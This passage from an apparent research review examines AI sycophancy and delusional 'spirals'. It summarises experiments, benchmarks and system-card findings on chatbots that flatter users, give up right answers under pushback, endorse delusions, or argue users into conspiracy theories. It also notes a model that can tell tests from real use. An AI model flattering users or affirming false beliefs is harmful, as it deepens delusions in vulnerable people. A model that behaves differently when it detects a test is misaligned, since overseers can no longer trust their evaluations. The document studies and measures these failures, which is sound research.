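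The published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behavior rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot did not (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26), and they were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The differences in how right they felt were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about an imaginary quarrel. In messages to the other person, 50% of the people given sycophantic replies apologized or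 admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

In one of the imaginary-dilemma experiments, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the reply changed their judgment by about the same amount whoever they thought had written it. In the models, a more trusted source has a larger effect, but that did not happen here or in the experiment with warning labels. One kind of trust did matter, since agreement had a larger effect on people who saw its source as objective.

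All these comparisons are between a chatbot that approved and one that disapproved, so a one-point gap could mean that agreement made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as implied approval.

### Three weeks of conversations

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each of 7 to 20 turns, about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which people might be about to do something unwise, so that agreeing with them could do harm.

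People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. This suggests that much of the one-point gap in the quarrel experiment came from the critical chatbot. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

A spiral should make people more certain, but one was unlikely to develop in this experiment because the software erased the history after every conversation and participants could pick a different topic each time. In the coupled models, a belief grows stronger because each conversation about it starts where the last one ended. Twelve conversations about twelve problems correspond to twelve short runs of the model, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen in one long run.

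Some effects did build up or persist, and they bore on participants' relationships with other people. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. They were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot left participants feeling more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. If someone no longer feels a need to ask a friend, the friend's scepticism can't correct their belief. These effects were small, around a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation.

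### What ordinary chatbots do

Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to flatter. Ordinary chatbots had mixed effects. Batista and Griffiths' ordinary chatbot slightly raised confidence, while Rathje and colleagues' standard models had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat.

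That chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, so a naive user who counted arguments would have moved further in the direction she already leaned. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82% expected participants with opposite leanings to move apart. Even a more flattering version of the chatbot left people no further apart than no chat did.

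The information the chatbot provided probably explains much of this. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate. In the number game, by contrast, an agreeable chatbot's examples were the only new evidence people had. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore improve someone's judgment on a question they know little about, if it also tells them things they would not have thought of. Brooks was in a worse position because there were no established facts about his new mathematics for the chatbot to report.

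### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tried to weaken false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence suited to their particular claims. A control group talked to GPT-4 Turbo about something unrelated. The conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched views, and the effect was still there two months later.

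*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in the code used to merge data had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues published corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

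*Just the Facts* (2026) reports another replication. Belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while the control group's fell by 1.4 points, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. Of the participants who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it. A single static message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so the conversation may have added only about 3 points.

As a rough estimate, if we treat these ratings as credences, the odds on the theory fell from 4.1 to 1.9, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 against it. Two facts in Chandra and colleagues' simulations provide slightly more evidence than that, though the conversation presumably contained many more than two. People seem to have discounted the evidence heavily or counted related points as one.

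Other experiments extended the method to harder cases. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, applied it to beliefs tied to a very old prejudice. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot fact-check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Their confidence fell more than that of people who only read that the claim was incorrect, so the reasons mattered as well as the contradiction.

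The strongest election deniers changed their beliefs most, which Bayes' rule doesn't predict. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 should lower a credence of 70% by about 18 points but a credence of 95% by only about 5. Perhaps people who give a rating of 95 are expressing loyalty or annoyance more than a considered probability. Some of the drop could also be regression to the mean, since people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one later.

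### Why the models predict both results

The person's updating rule can be the same in both kinds of experiment, but G, the rule that turns her message into a reply, differs. A sycophantic chatbot argues for whichever side she favors, while a debunking chatbot argues for a side fixed in advance and uses her message only to choose its arguments. The table applies Chandra and colleagues' settings to a naive user, counting each reply as one step.

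| Chatbot | Average step toward the falsehood at 80% credence | At 20% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with her | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Impartial | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Always argues against the falsehood | −1 | −1 |
| Always argues for the falsehood | +1 | +1 |

Only the first chatbot's effect depends on what the user believes, so only the first row contains a feedback loop. The debunking chatbot also does better than an impartial one because it never reports facts that happen to support the false claim.

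*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides something close to the last two rows in one set of four studies with 3,996 participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against it, and belief moved in whichever direction the model argued. Since the two groups started equally unsure, differences between believers and sceptics can't explain the result. A false belief can therefore strengthen simply because the chatbot argues for it, so a transcript of rising conviction is not enough to establish that user and chatbot are reinforcing each other in a loop.

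Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. Chandra and colleagues' factual sycophant was also weaker, but mainly because it had few facts to choose from. Either most conspiracy theories have few true but misleading facts to support them, or the model didn't find the best ones.

Two months after the conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiment, participants' belief had not returned to its old level. This fits Chandra and colleagues' model better than Ghosh and colleagues', in which the belief would drift back, though at a rate the equation doesn't specify. If a spiral's effects last as long as a correction's, a user may not recover just by staying away from the chatbot.

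### How much of the loop the experiments contain

Nearly all these experiments measure how a chatbot's replies change participants' beliefs, but not how the changed beliefs affect later replies. Rathje et al. and Cheng et al. told their chatbots at the outset to take the participant's side, then compared beliefs between groups. Neither comparison shows whether a participant's growing certainty made the chatbot agree more strongly.

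The number game comes closest to testing the feedback loop, because each new guess influenced the next sequence and participants rated their confidence every time. But the random sequences, which didn't depend on participants' guesses, were also more informative than the confirming ones, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the loop's effect. A better control would show each participant sequences that a chatbot had chosen to fit someone else's guesses, so the participant's own guesses would have no effect on them.

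Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a different kind of complete feedback loop in experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and they were slightly biased toward "sadder". An AI system trained on their answers was more biased than they were, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased too. The bias grew significantly more than it did when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the system's exaggeration of the bias and to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence. The loop ran from one group of people, through the training of a system, to another group, so it resembles the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues describe more than a private conversation.

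The experiments are also short. The median participant finished the number game in 5.4 minutes, and Brooks talked to ChatGPT for more than 3,000 times as long. Short experiments can't show whether a belief will level off or keep growing. Suppose two users start at 50% confidence and give each agreeing reply half its Bayesian weight. One forgets nothing, and the other loses 12% of her log-odds each round, like the person Ashinoff and colleagues simulated. After three agreeing replies they are at 65% and 63%, a difference that a typical experiment would miss. If the agreement continued, the first would eventually become certain, and the second would level off well short of certainty.

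## How agreeable are current chatbots, in the models' terms?

The experiments were too short to show where a spiral ends, so any forecast has to come from the models, which require a value for the agreement rate, π. Chandra and colleagues estimate π at 50% to 70% for leading chatbots. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it comes from a benchmark that measured something slightly different from π.

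### From changed answers to an agreement rate

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine and had a scripted user object to the answers. The objections ranged from a bare "are you sure?" to one with a fake citation. The chatbots switched to the user's side in 58.2% of 15,345 scored replies. They corrected a wrong answer in 43.5% of all replies and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 14.7%.

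Chandra and colleagues have a reason to count both changes from right to wrong and changes from wrong to right, because their sycophantic chatbot supports true opinions too. But the 58.2% includes flattery along with justified corrections, such as a chatbot fixing a wrong sum after being given the right answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the test, concentrates on changes from right to wrong and describes the others as "not clearly an error."

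The table puts three readings of the same data into Chandra and colleagues' settings. The last column is the chance that an undecided naive user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood. (The tipping points and chances are calculations from those settings.)

| What counts as agreement | π | Tipping point | Chance of a spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change toward the user, out of all replies | 58.2% | 57% | 35% |
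| Right to wrong, out of all replies | 14.7% | none | 6% |
| Right to wrong, out of replies that began with a right answer | at least 26% | at most 79% | at least 14% |

The model's threshold for a self-sustaining false belief is one in six, or 16.7%. The 58.2% figure is far above that and the 14.7% figure is just below it, so the same experiment can support the conclusion that spirals sustain themselves or that they eventually reverse, depending on which figure is used.

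However, the 14.7% is too low for this purpose because it is a share of all replies, including those where the chatbot's first answer was wrong and it had no right answer to give up. At least 43.5% of replies began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% began with a right one, and the chatbots abandoned at least 26% of those. Even without this correction, the rate ranged from 9.3% to 18.3% among the three chatbots, which puts them on different sides of the threshold.

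The 26% isn't quite π either. SycEval covers only replies to a user who objects, sometimes with invented evidence, and most messages in a conversation put less pressure on the chatbot, which would make 26% too high. But 26% could also be too low. A chatbot can check a sum, but it could not look up whether Brooks's new mathematics was sound, so it may have resisted pressure better in SycEval than it would have with him.

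The wording of the objection matters a lot. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, reran the test on three small open models and compared objections that named an answer with ones that only expressed doubt. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that took the user's side by 14 to 50 percentage points. The smallest increase is almost as large as the threshold. People in spirals usually name what they believe, so the higher rates probably fit their situation better.

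Gupta and colleagues also point out that a chatbot that gives in 20% of the time usually does not give in, so a test that records only its most probable answer would score it zero. Yet a π of 20% is enough to create a tipping point.

### Scripted, simulated and real users

Questions about algebra and medicine are very different from a conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. Several research groups have tested chatbots directly on delusional conversations. Their tests differ in who supplies the user's messages, who scores the replies and what happens after a bad reply.

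| Test | User's messages | Scoring | After a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench (August 2025) | Written by another model during the conversation | GPT-5, nine behaviors | The simulated user responds to it |
| The Psychogenic Machine (September 2025) | Written in advance by a clinician | GPT-4o-mini, three scores | The user's next message is the same as it would have been |
| Kirgis audit (April 2026) | Written by another model during the conversation | Two people and GPT-5, eight behaviors | The simulated user responds to it |
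| DelusionEval (August 2026) | Taken from real conversations | GPT-5.1, 16 behaviors | The researchers discard it and continue with the original chatbot's reply |

The scripted test is the easiest to express in the models' terms. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, gave eight models 16 conversations in which a user's delusion grows over 12 messages. Each reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it neither challenged nor confirmed it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. Suppose that a challenge moves the user one step toward the truth, agreement moves her one step toward the falsehood, and a neutral reply leaves her where she is. Then

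average step toward the falsehood = score − 1

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.34, a step of +0.34 per reply. GPT-4o scored 1.08, GPT-5 scored 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26. Four of the eight models scored above 1, so on average they would have pushed this user further into the delusion. The user's messages grew more delusional no matter how firmly the chatbot objected, so the test can't show whether an objection would have worked.

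The scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 can't occur in Chandra and colleagues' model when the user leans toward the falsehood. In that model, even an impartial chatbot moves her toward the truth by only 0.2 steps per reply on average, while GPT-5 moved her by 0.58 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.74. The model's 60:40 split of facts may suit headlines about a disputed question, but few facts support the idea that someone is a messiah. For delusional claims, it is therefore better to compare how many replies support the claim with how many oppose it than to calculate π.

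Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, uses a simulated user instead of a script. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the open-source model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 grades each reply for behaviors such as delusion reinforcement, escalation and pushback. At launch, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

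The scores depend partly on the character that Kimi K2 plays. Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on Spiral-Bench, but it had the best result in *The Psychogenic Machine* and did well with other simulated people in tests that Tim Hua ran for *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). Hua concluded that Claude was susceptible to the "seeker" in particular. In the coupled system's terms, a score from a simulated conversation reflects both the chatbot's replies and the simulated user's rule for reacting to them, and nobody has checked that rule against real people.

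### The same model in a different window

Researchers usually test a chatbot through its API, the connection that software developers use, while most people use an app or a website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website. They ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening prompts, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back.

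GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed slightly less through the API. Testing only through the API could therefore make a chatbot look worse or better than it is for ordinary users. The difference between models was larger, with GPT-4o showing three times as much negative behavior as GPT-5 on the website.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn on the website, more than its rate of pushback. This does not imply an agreement rate of nearly 100%, because graders weighted each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark several in one reply. An average of 1 could mean mild flattery in every reply or strong flattery in a third of them. The two human graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at only 0.41, but Kirgis and colleagues found the same main results whichever grader they used.

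Averages over a conversation also don't show when a behavior occurs. Both models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A user whose conviction is growing needs the suggestion late in the conversation. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while saying it was in an ambulance and then at the hospital. GPT-5 responded encouragingly and did not mention that this was odd.

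Results for the chat version of GPT-5 are the biggest problem for assigning a chatbot a stable value of π. When Paech tested it through the API in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint in early October and found roughly the reverse, so a benchmark result may describe a chatbot that users can no longer reach, even though its name hasn't changed. OpenAI also offered more than one model under the name GPT-5, which may be why GPT-5 appeared among the safest models at Spiral-Bench's launch.

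In Spiral-Bench and in this audit, a chatbot's own bad replies stay in the conversation, so it has a chance to recover from them. But average scores, even when calculated for each turn, don't show how often a chatbot returns to realistic replies after endorsing a delusion.

### Has agreement with delusions fallen?

DelusionEval gives the best comparison between older and newer models because every model answers the same real messages. Moore and colleagues measured each behavior on its own set of up to 50 conversation excerpts, chosen because the original chatbot showed that behavior. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the behavior.

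| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Attributed grand significance | Praised or affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 38.6 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 54.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 45.3 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 49.6 | 79.4 |
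| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 73.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

OpenAI's latest models almost never endorse delusions on this test, though the rate doubled between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o before it fell. Praise has fallen much less, and GPT-5.4 affirms the user about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did. Among Google's models, endorsement of delusions fell by almost half between the two Pro models but rose between the two cheaper Flash-Lite models, so people who use a company's free or fast version may not benefit from improvements in its best one.

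If validation changes beliefs as little as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that praises the user without endorsing her theory may have little direct effect on her credence.

More than half of the replies from Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed the delusion. Supporting replies must outnumber opposing ones, so a naive user who gave each reply equal weight would on average become more convinced. For the other models, we can't tell which way the user's belief would move, because DelusionEval doesn't count contradictions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, endorsed delusions in 12.3% of its replies. The user's belief would tend to fall if it contradicted her in 30% of them, but rise if it contradicted her in 5% and changed the subject in the rest.

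These rates come from some of the worst stretches of conversation from 18 people, and they don't apply to ordinary use. The automated judge that scored them matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, and the researchers had set its cutoffs to avoid false alarms, so it may have missed some endorsements.

DelusionEval covers only models that were available by early May 2026. Botas and colleagues' Pander Scores cover some newer ones, but only for single messages. Developers' own reports give a partial picture of the rest. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies that are excessively discouraging or dismissive. That increase is also a problem in the belief-updating models, since a chatbot that opposes whatever the user says would talk her out of true ideas as well as false ones. Anthropic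 also found that Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behavior have been modest so far, but they are a reason for caution about any test with a simulated user.

The mental-health evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) cover suicide and self-harm and disordered eating, but not delusions. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. That pressure came from system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, and not from a user's beliefs, so the finding may not apply to how the model responds to a delusion. OpenAI explains in its system card for *GPT-5.5 Instant* that it tests the model without the additional safeguards around it. That makes sense for checking the model itself, but the results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT.

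External tests of ordinary flattery still show differences between companies. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (October 2026) used language models to rate replies about personal and work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts, so a single chatbot may need different values of π for different subjects.

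### What a benchmark would have to record

A coupled model needs G, the rule that turns a message and a conversation into a reply. To estimate it, a benchmark would have to record whether each reply supported the user's claim, opposed it or did neither, and how those chances depend on three things:

chances of support and opposition = function of (user's stated confidence, turn number, earlier replies)

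Researchers have measured parts of this function separately. The Pander Score covers the user's confidence. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) counts the rounds of pushback a model withstands before it gives in. If a chatbot had the same one-in-six chance of giving in every round, 52% of conversations would include a concession by the fourth round. If concessions became more likely in later rounds, a single agreement rate would not describe the chatbot correctly.

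Conversation length may affect different chatbot behaviors differently. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional behavior also increased with length. The researchers detected no effect on sycophancy, so a benchmark that tracked only praise could miss these increases.

The largest gap is the effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues found had the most accumulated influence in real conversations. A researcher could adapt DelusionEval by keeping the user's messages and replacing the chatbot's original replies with sober ones. The difference in the next reply would measure how much of the agreement comes from the chatbot's consistency with itself. Another version could insert a single bad reply and record how many turns the chatbot takes to recover.

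Replaying fixed conversations suits this purpose better than simulating live ones. In a live spiral, the user's confidence, the turn number and the number of bad replies all rise together, so researchers can't tell which one made the chatbot more agreeable. In a replay, they can change one and hold the others constant.

The work would be large but affordable. Five levels of confidence, four lengths and three kinds of history make 60 combinations. Distinguishing a rate of 14.7% from the 16.7% threshold takes about 1,300 replies, so covering every combination would require about 80,000. Moore and colleagues estimate that their 45 runs, each with several thousand replies, cost about $3,500 in total. Suitable conversations are harder to get. Few people are willing to share transcripts from the worst weeks of their lives. Removing names and other identifying details from a long transcript is also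 slow, so Moore and colleagues kept their main test to 20 messages at a time.
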